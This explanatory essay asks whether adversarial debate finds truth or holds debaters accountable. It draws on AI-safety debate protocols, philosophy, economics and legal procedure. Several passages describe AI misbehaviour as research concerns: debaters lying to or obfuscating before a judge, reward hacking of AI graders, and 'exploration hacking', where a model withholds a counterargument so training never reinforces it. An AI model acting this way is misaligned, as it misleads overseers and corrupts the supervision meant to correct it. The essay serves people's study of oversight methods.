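# Does adversarial debate produce truth or make reasoning accountable?

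## Two things a debate could be for

In an adversarial debate, two parties argue against each other before a judge, who decides between them. Barristers do this in front of a jury, and students do it in competitions. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way to supervise AI models, with two models arguing and a person or a weaker model judging.

Supporters of debate hope it will do two different things, and it can do either without the other. The first is to lead the judge to the truth. The second is to make the debaters state reasons that other people can check and hold them to, even if nobody is persuaded.

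### One debate, from question to reward

The AI version comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. The paper describes a game in which two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks the agent who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can.

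In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two well-informed opponents chose to pursue, not the full list of considerations (the beaches, the Alaskan summer, the merits of Hawaii). An agent that changes its answer halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk.

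In the original game, the two agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one agent the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they know which side ought to win. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using human debaters and questions about short stories that the judge had not read. The judge first assigned a probability to each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and supported them with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge could comment, ask questions, revise the probabilities, and either stop or accept a small penalty to continue. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on that debater's answer. If the final probabilities were 80% and 20%, the winner scored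 about −0.3 and the loser about −2.3.

In a newer form of debate, the proposer-and-critic format, one party gives an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model instead of a person grades the work. Reward hacking means exploiting the grader's mistakes. The judge, a weaker model, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

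### Why supervisors want this

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, followed by tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when done, such as a robot's backflip. The hardest have answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out too. Debate continues this exchange until the dispute reaches something the person can settle.

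Michael and colleagues point out that when raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that try to solve this problem by letting people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Debate is one such method. It is attractive because the judge only has to recognise an error that a capable opponent has pointed out, rather than find it. That depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

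### The truth effect, and what to compare it with

A judge who gives the right verdict after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. Researchers therefore compare debate with simpler baselines, and they mostly use two.

In direct answering, the judge answers the question with no help. This baseline controls for what the judge already knew. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and assigned the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the supervisor has a single expert they cannot trust, and cannot tell when that expert is misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday chatbot use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's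 answer is in much the same position as the judge.

How much debate appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. If a hypothetical judge gets 60 of 100 questions right when answering directly, 52 after a consultancy and 63 after a debate, then debate is 11 points better than consultancy but only 3 points better than direct answering. Real results can look similar. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but had little or no advantage over direct answering when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. They thought consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time.

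The truth effect of a debate is how much it raises the judge's chance of a correct verdict, compared with a stated baseline. Measuring it requires an answer key, and the result depends only on the verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 set-up, for example, the judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is, so a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a full success.

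### What it would mean for a debate to hold someone to account

"Accountability" is a vaguer word. The most useful definition for this purpose comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union really lacked accountability. He complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

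Bovens adds some conditions that matter for debate. Consequences need only be possible, not actually imposed, and they can come from a body other than the forum. For example, an audit office can expose waste that only parliament can punish. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body is guaranteed to scrutinise it. Accountability mostly concerns past conduct, though people who expect to answer for their actions later may well behave differently beforehand.

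Most of this applies easily to an AI debate. The debater is the actor. The judge is the forum, and so is anyone with authority who reads the transcript afterwards. The rules oblige the debater to explain itself, since a debater with no argument will normally lose. The verdict is the judgement, and the reward is the consequence.

Debate matches Bovens's description of accountability less closely in other ways. Bovens has the forum ask the questions, whereas in a debate the opponent asks most of them, and the judge in Irving and colleagues' game only reads. The "conduct" is also hard to identify, because in the 2024 and 2026 experiments the debating models reasoned in private before they spoke, and the judge saw only the finished argument. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not rule out accountability. On its reading of Bovens, a forum judges the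 explanation an actor offers, not the unobservable process behind it. The paper also concedes that an AI system is not a legal person, and proposes treating it as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons help an auditor trace a fault back to the people who chose its training data.

The reward is a bigger difficulty. It depends on the verdict, so a debater isn't penalized for a false figure that the judge misses. If nobody reads the transcript again, the debater is accountable only to the judge, and the kinds of error that judge tends to miss go unchecked.

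Irving and colleagues mainly want debate for training, and they note that once the agents are trained, it is enough to take the answer and skip the argument. This usefully saves time for someone who cares only about truth, provided the training worked, but someone who cares about accountability loses most of the benefit, because the answer people rely on comes with no reasons given for it.

The accountability effect is how much a debate makes the debaters' reasons explicit, open to challenge and checkable by others, and how much it penalizes debaters for getting them wrong. Unlike the truth effect, much of it can be assessed without knowing the correct answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave models moral dilemmas that have no agreed solution and graded how well each model defended its verdict against critical questions,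 without grading whether the verdict was right.

### Whose mind is supposed to change?

People often say that debate does or doesn't change minds without specifying whether they mean those of the debaters, the judge or the wider audience. Zenker, van Laar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Goals and Functions of Public Argumentation* that scholars of argument have long built different theories around different listeners. Dialectical theories focus on convincing an opponent who tests the argument, and rhetorical theories on persuading a larger audience that does not answer back. Another tradition puts producing knowledge first, which is a different goal from persuasion because an audience can be persuaded of something false.

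If the claim is about the debaters, it means that opponents change each other's minds. That may happen in a good seminar. In an AI debate with assigned sides, it isn't supposed to happen, and a debater that concedes has lost. (Training does change the models between debates, but in response to reward, which need not go to the better argument.) Evidence that people rarely change their minds when they argue face to face is therefore a poor guide to whether a third person would learn something by listening.

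If the claim is about the judge, experimenters can test it directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two statements they believed and how confident they were, showed them a debate, and asked again. The debaters' positions stayed fixed throughout. The researchers counted changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because judges who change their minds are not necessarily better informed.

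The wider audience is everyone else who hears the debate or reads the record, perhaps years later. A single line in a transcript may change one reader's mind about one claim long after the debate ends. The truth effect concerns only the judge, while the accountability effect doesn't require anyone to change their mind on the day.

### A bridge that is not safe

An invented case shows how a debate can have one effect without the other. A town has to decide whether a bridge design is safe. The design is unsafe because the bridge can carry only 30 tonnes, and lorries from a nearby quarry weigh 36. Two engineers argue before a judge, one for the design and one against.

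In one version of the hearing, the engineer for the design says that the heaviest vehicle on that road weighs 20 tonnes. Her opponent asks for her source, and she names the county traffic survey. The judge accepts her answer and wrongly approves the bridge. But the transcript records the figure and the source she gave, so when an inspector later opens the survey and finds the 36-tonne lorries, he knows which claim was false and who made it.

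In another version, the engineer against the design says firmly that he has seen plenty of bridges like this and would not let his family drive over it. His opponent mumbles. The judge correctly rejects the design, but does so because the first engineer sounded sure of himself. The transcript contains no load figure, source or anything else an inspector could test. If the confident engineer had argued for the design, the judge would have approved it for the same reason.

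| | Others can check the reasons | Nothing to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge decides correctly** | The opponent produces the survey showing 36-tonne lorries, and the judge rejects the design. | The opponent sounds confident, and the judge rejects the design. |
| **Judge decides wrongly** | The judge approves the design, and an inspector later finds the false load figure in the transcript. | The design's advocate sounds confident, and the judge approves it. Nobody can later point to the claim that misled the judge. |

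Whether debate produces truth depends on how often judges are right over many debates, so one correct verdict isn't enough to show that it does. A judge who relies on confidence will do well only where confident debaters tend to be right, and AI debaters trained against such a judge have a strong incentive to sound confident. Pointing out a mistake that can be checked is valuable if someone checks it before the decision is acted on, but much less so if the check comes after the harm is done.

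The columns of the table may not be independent of the rows, either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on code and logic problems, adding a critic helped the judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify rather than as testimony. If that holds more widely, asking the confident engineer for a load figure would have given the judge better grounds for the verdict and the inspector something to check.

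## The case that debate finds the truth

The best-known argument that open dispute leads to truth comes from John Stuart Mill's case against censorship in *On Liberty* (1859). If a silenced opinion is true, he wrote, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from defending the truth against it. Most often, he thought, it contains part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. He also argued that even our best-supported beliefs deserve confidence only because anyone is free to try to prove them wrong.

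Mill thought free discussion mainly benefits calmer bystanders who hear both sides, and conceded that it often makes partisans more extreme. AI debate is likewise meant to benefit the judge more than the debaters. But Mill also wanted people to hear an opinion from someone who really believes it, and would accept a skilful devil's advocate only where no real opponent exists. Experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer use a devil's advocate from the start.

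The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned this line of thought into a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, his book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) applied the traditional aims of possessing truth and avoiding error to social practices such as argument, science and law. On this approach, a way of arguing is good if it tends to leave people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Goldman (2003) dealt only with factual argument, not arguments about what to do. Goldman's claim is also about argument done well, so it doesn't settle what happens when the arguers care only about winning.

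In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the information a decision-maker needs. They assumed that the information is verifiable, meaning a party can withhold a document but can't forge one.

Suppose that only the engineer who favours the bridge design turns up, and she never mentions traffic. A shrewd judge who knows that lorry weights matter, and knows which verdict she wants, will take her silence as a bad sign, because she would have produced the traffic survey if it helped her. Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge this well informed may not need a second party. A judge who doesn't know that lorry weights matter won't notice the gap and needs an opponent to point it out. If the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed, each will want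 to reveal what the other would like to hide, and this competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for expertise and suspicion. But two contractors who would both profit from building the bridge would both withhold an unfavourable survey. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, all the facts come out if, whatever they are, some party wants them known.

The false 20-tonne figure from the bridge hearing could not occur in this model, because nobody can misreport. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) covers a setting where people can fabricate data but doing so uses up resources, as when a manager takes staff off useful work to do it. The paper finds that only one way of consulting informed people is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. It is close to the format of a debate, with parties who have opposed interests heard in public, one after another.

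### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

A person supervising an advanced AI system has a harder problem than a judge waiting for a document, because even if both sides disclose everything, the person may not be able to follow it. Irving and colleagues therefore base their 2018 proposal on the claim that, in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false statement consistent with everything the opponent might ask about, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Under their rules, the opponent can win by exposing one flaw, even if the liar has made several other points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

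Their example is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are in some range. In a small version, Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie between 0 and 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes in the range.

The rules require Alice to divide her total between the two halves of the range. The true counts are four and two, so if her figures add up to seven, at least one must be false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice then has to divide that half the same way.

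| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, and 3 in 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, and 2 in 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, and 1 in 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is |

The judge now tests one number. Fifteen is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged her count there. If she had said six at the start, she could have divided the total truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The full tree of possible disputes ends in 16 numbers, and the debate reached just one of them. A range of about a billion numbers takes 30 divisions, and the judge still tests only one number.

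All of this depends on Bob knowing the true count in each half, since otherwise he can't tell which half to challenge.

### How far a limited judge can reach

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them, and Irving and colleagues use these classes to estimate how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a procedure, H, whose running time stays manageable as questions get longer. H alone can answer only the problems in the class P, but it can handle the class NP if a helper proposes a solution for it to check. A large sudoku, for example, may be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For a question q, the helper needs some solution x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x).

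With an opponent in the game, Alice needs a statement x that survives every reply y Bob could make, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange extends this alternation of ∃ and ∀. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit is one such problem. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

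The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, some fast judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what people can supervise.

Even so, the judge might have far too much to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They keep this number small by having Alice write out an entire calculation, one elementary step at a time, while Bob names a single step that he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result Alice wrote for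 that step and its two inputs, which are one bit each, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge reads no more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, plus three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But this measure covers only the judge's time, so Alice's transcript may be enormous. The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

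The 2018 proposal came with one small experiment, now mainly of historical interest. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Given six non-blank pixels picked at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit at the start, the results fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

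The test favored debate. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them, like Milgrom and Roberts's parties, who couldn't forge documents. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides, so the experiment didn't show whether models can learn to debate well. The baseline of random pixels was also weak, since a single honest helper who picked the most telling pixels might also have beaten it. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the honest debater wasn't allowed to reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have had ink.

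They also tried an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult because a false claim about a pixel gave the opponent an easy way to win.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In the counting game, Bob always knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems, in which the honest debater often didn't know where the error was. A dishonest debater could frequently build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Researchers now use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

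Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be practically impossible to factor. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, so they can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that there is a mistake somewhere in the proof that the quick test works. Whichever step the judge checks in either argument will almost certainly be correct.

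This trick might not fool anyone, because a judge could learn that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim and then repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected false claims to build on.

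A rule against long and fragile arguments would hurt honest debaters too. Some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 steps before they were half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the truth on a single step.

The objection seriously weakens the hopes raised by the PSPACE result, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the computing power to verify. An expert may be rightly confident for reasons that come from long experience and don't break down into steps a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano think an argument deserves trust if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it.

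### Protocols that limit the damage

One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is for a debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, while the opponent looks for a bad step. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater does on the order of T log T work, only a little more than solving it. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets, so a person checking a contract would look at a fixed number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

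The protocol requires a full written argument, so the debaters can't save work by going into detail only where they disagree, as they did in the counting game. It also doesn't help when an expert's knowledge can't be broken down into steps.

Prover-estimator debate restores the shortcut by giving Bob an easier job. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each subclaim is, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and so on until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

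Alice can't benefit from an error that she can't find either. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error again at the next level, he will be off by about one point.

But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, a little doubt about each is enough to undermine it. The protocol therefore works for her only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε.

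In their example, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, critics would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. That gives a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them are essential, a single error invalidates it and ρ is 100.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since a dishonest Alice still can't win on average. That guarantee holds over many questions rather than for each one, and it assumes that Bob can adapt his strategy to the Alice he faces. His workload also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The first version of the paper had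 an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.

Those three also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on some question support her, when most don't. She must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. After ten random checks, the chance that he has found none is under 6%. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single wrong one would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure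 of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument instead.

Bob therefore needs no special skill at finding errors. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the debate's depth. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, the debate needs on the order of 64 repetitions, while the full tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions without any assumption about how those answers relate to one another.

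This reply leaves much of the original objection in place. Barnes and Christiano had said that a large argument deserves trust when only many errors could overturn it, and the new protocol requires arguments to meet that condition. If Li and colleagues are right, the restriction will remain until theorists can assume more about human judgment. How much it matters depends on the subject. Claims that rest on many independent studies will often be stable, but long proofs are not, because every link is essential. Splitting such a proof in two at each level lowers ρ to 2, but twenty levels still require about a million repetitions, so someone still has to write out every step.

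### What the theorems guarantee, and what practice would need

In all these results, the verdict is correct if the debaters play optimally and the judge is reliable enough on the small questions that remain at the end. In the newer models, people's answers to those small questions also define what counts as correct, so if people regularly get one kind of question wrong, a perfectly played debate will reproduce their mistake.

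The theorems don't require debaters to believe what they say, although Mill wanted sincere advocates. Bob needs no opinion about the papers he picks at random, and "honest" in the proofs means only that a debater answers correctly or follows the prescribed strategy. The theorems also don't guarantee that an audience will be persuaded, or will even understand the answer. The judge in the counting game learns that 15 isn't prime and that Alice's total was therefore wrong, but never sees a list of the six primes.

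In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate in practice. It did so in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The use in question is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a sealed datacentre, in runs of about 12 hours. The researchers compare debate with an ideal process, far too expensive to run, in which judges would consider every possible argument and counterargument. Debate has to reach the same answers as that process, and those answers have to be true. The sketch depends on several further assumptions:

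- Training has to find the best strategies, since the theorems describe optimal play. A model might deliberately avoid a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about, so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI uses the term "exploration hacking" for this and had no robust way to rule it out. Li and colleagues argue that training should be easier under their protocol, because neither debater's best strategy depends on the other's.
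- Step-by-step argument has to suit the question. Some truths may be knowable only through experience of many examples. Some falsehoods can look proven, for instance when a debater uses a word in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another. Barnes and Christiano had dealt with shifting meanings by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know where the dispute had gone since. Prover-estimator debate has no such check.
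- The arguments have to be stable. The researchers weren't yet sure how to support this assumption, and left the space for evidence blank.
- The people answering the final questions must not make serious systematic errors, and neither must any model that stands in for them to save time. Random errors should average out over training.
- The system must not get worse once it is in use. The proposed remedy is to keep holding debates about its work and to keep retraining it on the results.
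- A few mistakes must not be disastrous, because retraining corrects errors only after they happen. For this reason the agent works in a sealed datacentre, which the developers reset after every run. They would use a research paper it produced only if the paper survived every one of a series of repeated debates.

The researchers left out questions involving value judgments, and thought people would have fewer systematic biases about technical AI research than about most subjects. They concluded that nobody could yet build a strong safety argument on the sketch, even for this restricted use.

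## The case that debate makes debaters answerable for their reasons

UK AISI's sketch leaves out questions involving value judgments, and Goldman's account leaves out arguments about what to do. People who value debate for its accountability tend to start with those questions, because they are common in politics and often have no correct answer for a judge to find.

### Why a debate can succeed when nobody agrees

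Kock (2017), in *Deliberative Rhetoric*, separates arguing about what is true from arguing about what to do. Cosmologists who disagree about the Big Bang can't both be right, even if nobody ever finds out which is. Voters who disagree about tax and welfare want different things, and each side may admit that the other has good reasons but give those reasons less weight. Like Aristotle, Kock holds that a choice is neither true nor false, so no argument can prove it, and people who have heard every reason may reasonably still disagree. He accepts that many disputes mix the two kinds of question.

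An audience can still learn much more from such a debate about the reasons on each side. Kock has studied political debates in Denmark and the European Union, and his editor, Hans Hansen, describes in the book's preface how often political debaters give no argument for their views or ignore objections they know about. Kock thinks voters should demand better. He compares deliberation to weighing, which should include every relevant reason, so a politician who ignores a serious objection leaves something off the scales. A minister who wants lower taxes should have to say which services would lose money. Voters can then accept or reject the trade-off without anyone being factually wrong.

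Some theorists of argument give persuasion an even smaller role. They hold that to argue is to make a reason apparent, and that speakers can then use that reason for many purposes. Early campaigners for women's suffrage in the United States, for example, argued partly to show that what they were doing wasn't ridiculous, which they could do without persuading any opponents.

Lambek (2024), in *The Constitutive Power of Public Debate*, reviews the arguments for and against public debates. One argument in favour is that opponents and moderators can press a speaker for reasons, and make the speaker put them in terms the public can understand and examine. But an opponent presses only where the two disagree. In Toronto in 2018, David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, debated whether the future of western politics was populist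 or liberal. Frum defended such events as a way to expose bad ideas. Critics objected that both men were on the right. Neither had much reason to attack an assumption they shared, just as Milgrom and Roberts's two contractors would both have kept quiet about an unfavourable survey.

Lambek also reports a worry about what audiences learn from the format itself. Someone who watches a debate on vaccine safety may remember only that vaccines are controversial, even if the sceptic's reasons proved weak.

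Cardiff University's *Why even bother with political debate?* (2018) makes the more modest case that you can learn what an opponent counts as a good reason while still believing he has his facts wrong. Forrai (2016), in *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue*, describes how debate can similarly clarify a speaker's own position. A philosopher will usually reach a clear statement of her view faster if a colleague raises objections and points out ambiguities than if she works alone. The argument theorist Douglas Walton changed his definition of a persuasion dialogue so that clarifying the issue counts as a success alongside resolving it. Forrai, however, considers clearer ideas a welcome side effect rather than a main goal.

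Understanding and clarity fall short of accountability, though, because two people can come to understand each other's views much better without either having to justify their own.

### Keeping track of what someone has said

To hold a speaker to a claim, people first have to agree on what the speaker claimed. The philosopher Charles Hamblin addressed this in 1970 by giving each speaker a commitment store, a running public record of what that speaker has asserted, conceded or withdrawn. Later theorists used the idea in games with rules for what each move adds to or removes from the record. In the games Forrai describes, a speaker who is asked why something is true can either give an argument for it or deny being committed to it.

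In the bridge hearing, the engineer arguing for the design named the county traffic survey as her source, and the judge accepted her answer. Suppose her opponent had kept questioning her.

| Line | Move | What she is committed to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her opponent asks the weight of the heaviest vehicle on the road. | Nothing yet. |
| 2 | She answers that it is 20 tonnes. | The heaviest vehicle weighs 20 tonnes. |
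| 3 | He asks how she knows. | The same claim, for which she now owes a reason. |
| 4 | She cites the page on buses in the county traffic survey. | The heaviest vehicle weighs 20 tonnes, and the survey's page on buses supports this. |
| 5 | He asks whether that page covers the quarry's lorries. | The same claims, and she owes an answer. |
| 6 | She admits that it doesn't, and limits her claim to buses. | The heaviest bus weighs 20 tonnes, and the page she cited doesn't cover lorries. |

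At line 6 she could have defended her original claim, but the lorries weigh 36 tonnes according to the survey, and the bridge can carry only 30. If she had insisted that the page covered lorries, she would have put a false statement on the record, and anyone with the survey could have disproved it. She could also have withdrawn the figure. Instead she qualified it, which leaves her with a true claim about buses that no longer shows the bridge is strong enough for the traffic.

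The judge might approve the design anyway, since nothing in these six lines establishes what the lorries weigh. But everyone, including the judge, can now see that the case for the design lacks evidence of their weight. An inspector would want the full transcript as well as the final state of her store, because only the transcript shows that she began with a figure for every vehicle when she had evidence just for buses.

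Speakers also rely on things they never state. One of Walton's games gives each player a hidden store of such commitments. If a player tries to deny one, it is revealed and the opponent can use it. Suppose the engineer has just relied on the survey, but when her opponent turns to its page on lorries, she replies that the survey is unreliable. By relying on it, she has arguably committed herself to trusting it. Walton's game fixes the hidden commitments from the start, but in a real hearing somebody has to judge what she had implicitly accepted, and she may have a good explanation for trusting one page and doubting another.

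### Different procedures for facts and for fairness

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed an influential theory of legal procedure that recommends adversarial hearings for reasons that have little to do with finding the truth. They published it in *A Theory of Procedure* in 1978, after a decade of American proposals for a "science court" to settle scientific questions that affected public policy. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their argument and tests parts of it.

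Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of dispute. In a cognitive conflict, everyone involved benefits from the right answer, as scientists ideally do. In a conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss. The two sides won't agree that any one outcome is correct, so the aim is to divide what is at stake justly between them. Thibaut and Walker put lawsuits and criminal trials in this category.

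For cognitive conflicts, Thibaut and Walker recommended an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official both gathers the evidence and decides. A single investigator can follow one search strategy, which makes finding the relevant evidence more likely and leaves less to keep track of. For conflicts of interest, they recommended an adversarial procedure, in which the official still decides but the parties investigate and present their own cases. The parties know the particulars of their own situation, and people who control how their case is presented tend to see the result as fair. Thibaut and Walker accepted that evidence from self-interested parties might be biased. For the rare disputes that combine both kinds of conflict, they proposed using one procedure to settle the facts and then another to decide the fair outcome.

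An experiment Thibaut and Walker ran with Allan Lind gives some support to this advice, which counts against the hope that debate will find facts. People acting as advocates searched for facts roughly as diligently as people acting as neutral investigators, but passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client. The investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts at nearly the same rate. An opponent who had found the missing facts would have supplied them, so the omissions should do the most damage when only one side knows a fact. Another of their experiments favoured the adversarial procedure. The outcomes of similar earlier cases influenced decision-makers in the inquisitorial version but not those who heard opposing advocates.

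Sevier replies that Thibaut and Walker were wrong to treat every legal case as mainly a matter of justice. In his experiments, members of the public saw a whodunit murder case as mostly about truth. They also saw the liability stage of a trial as mainly about truth and the punishment stage as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. Sevier measured what people regard as legitimate, not which procedure gets the facts right, so his results count more against the way Thibaut and Walker sorted cases than against their advice on finding facts. The appeal to fairness may also depend on what people are used to. A study he cites found that Americans thought adversarial hearings fairer, while Dutch participants thought the opposite.

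Justice in Thibaut and Walker's sense comes from the parties' control over their own cases. This also differs from accountability, because a party could have plenty of control without ever answering a difficult question. Adversarial trials are useful for accountability because the other side's lawyer can ask such questions.

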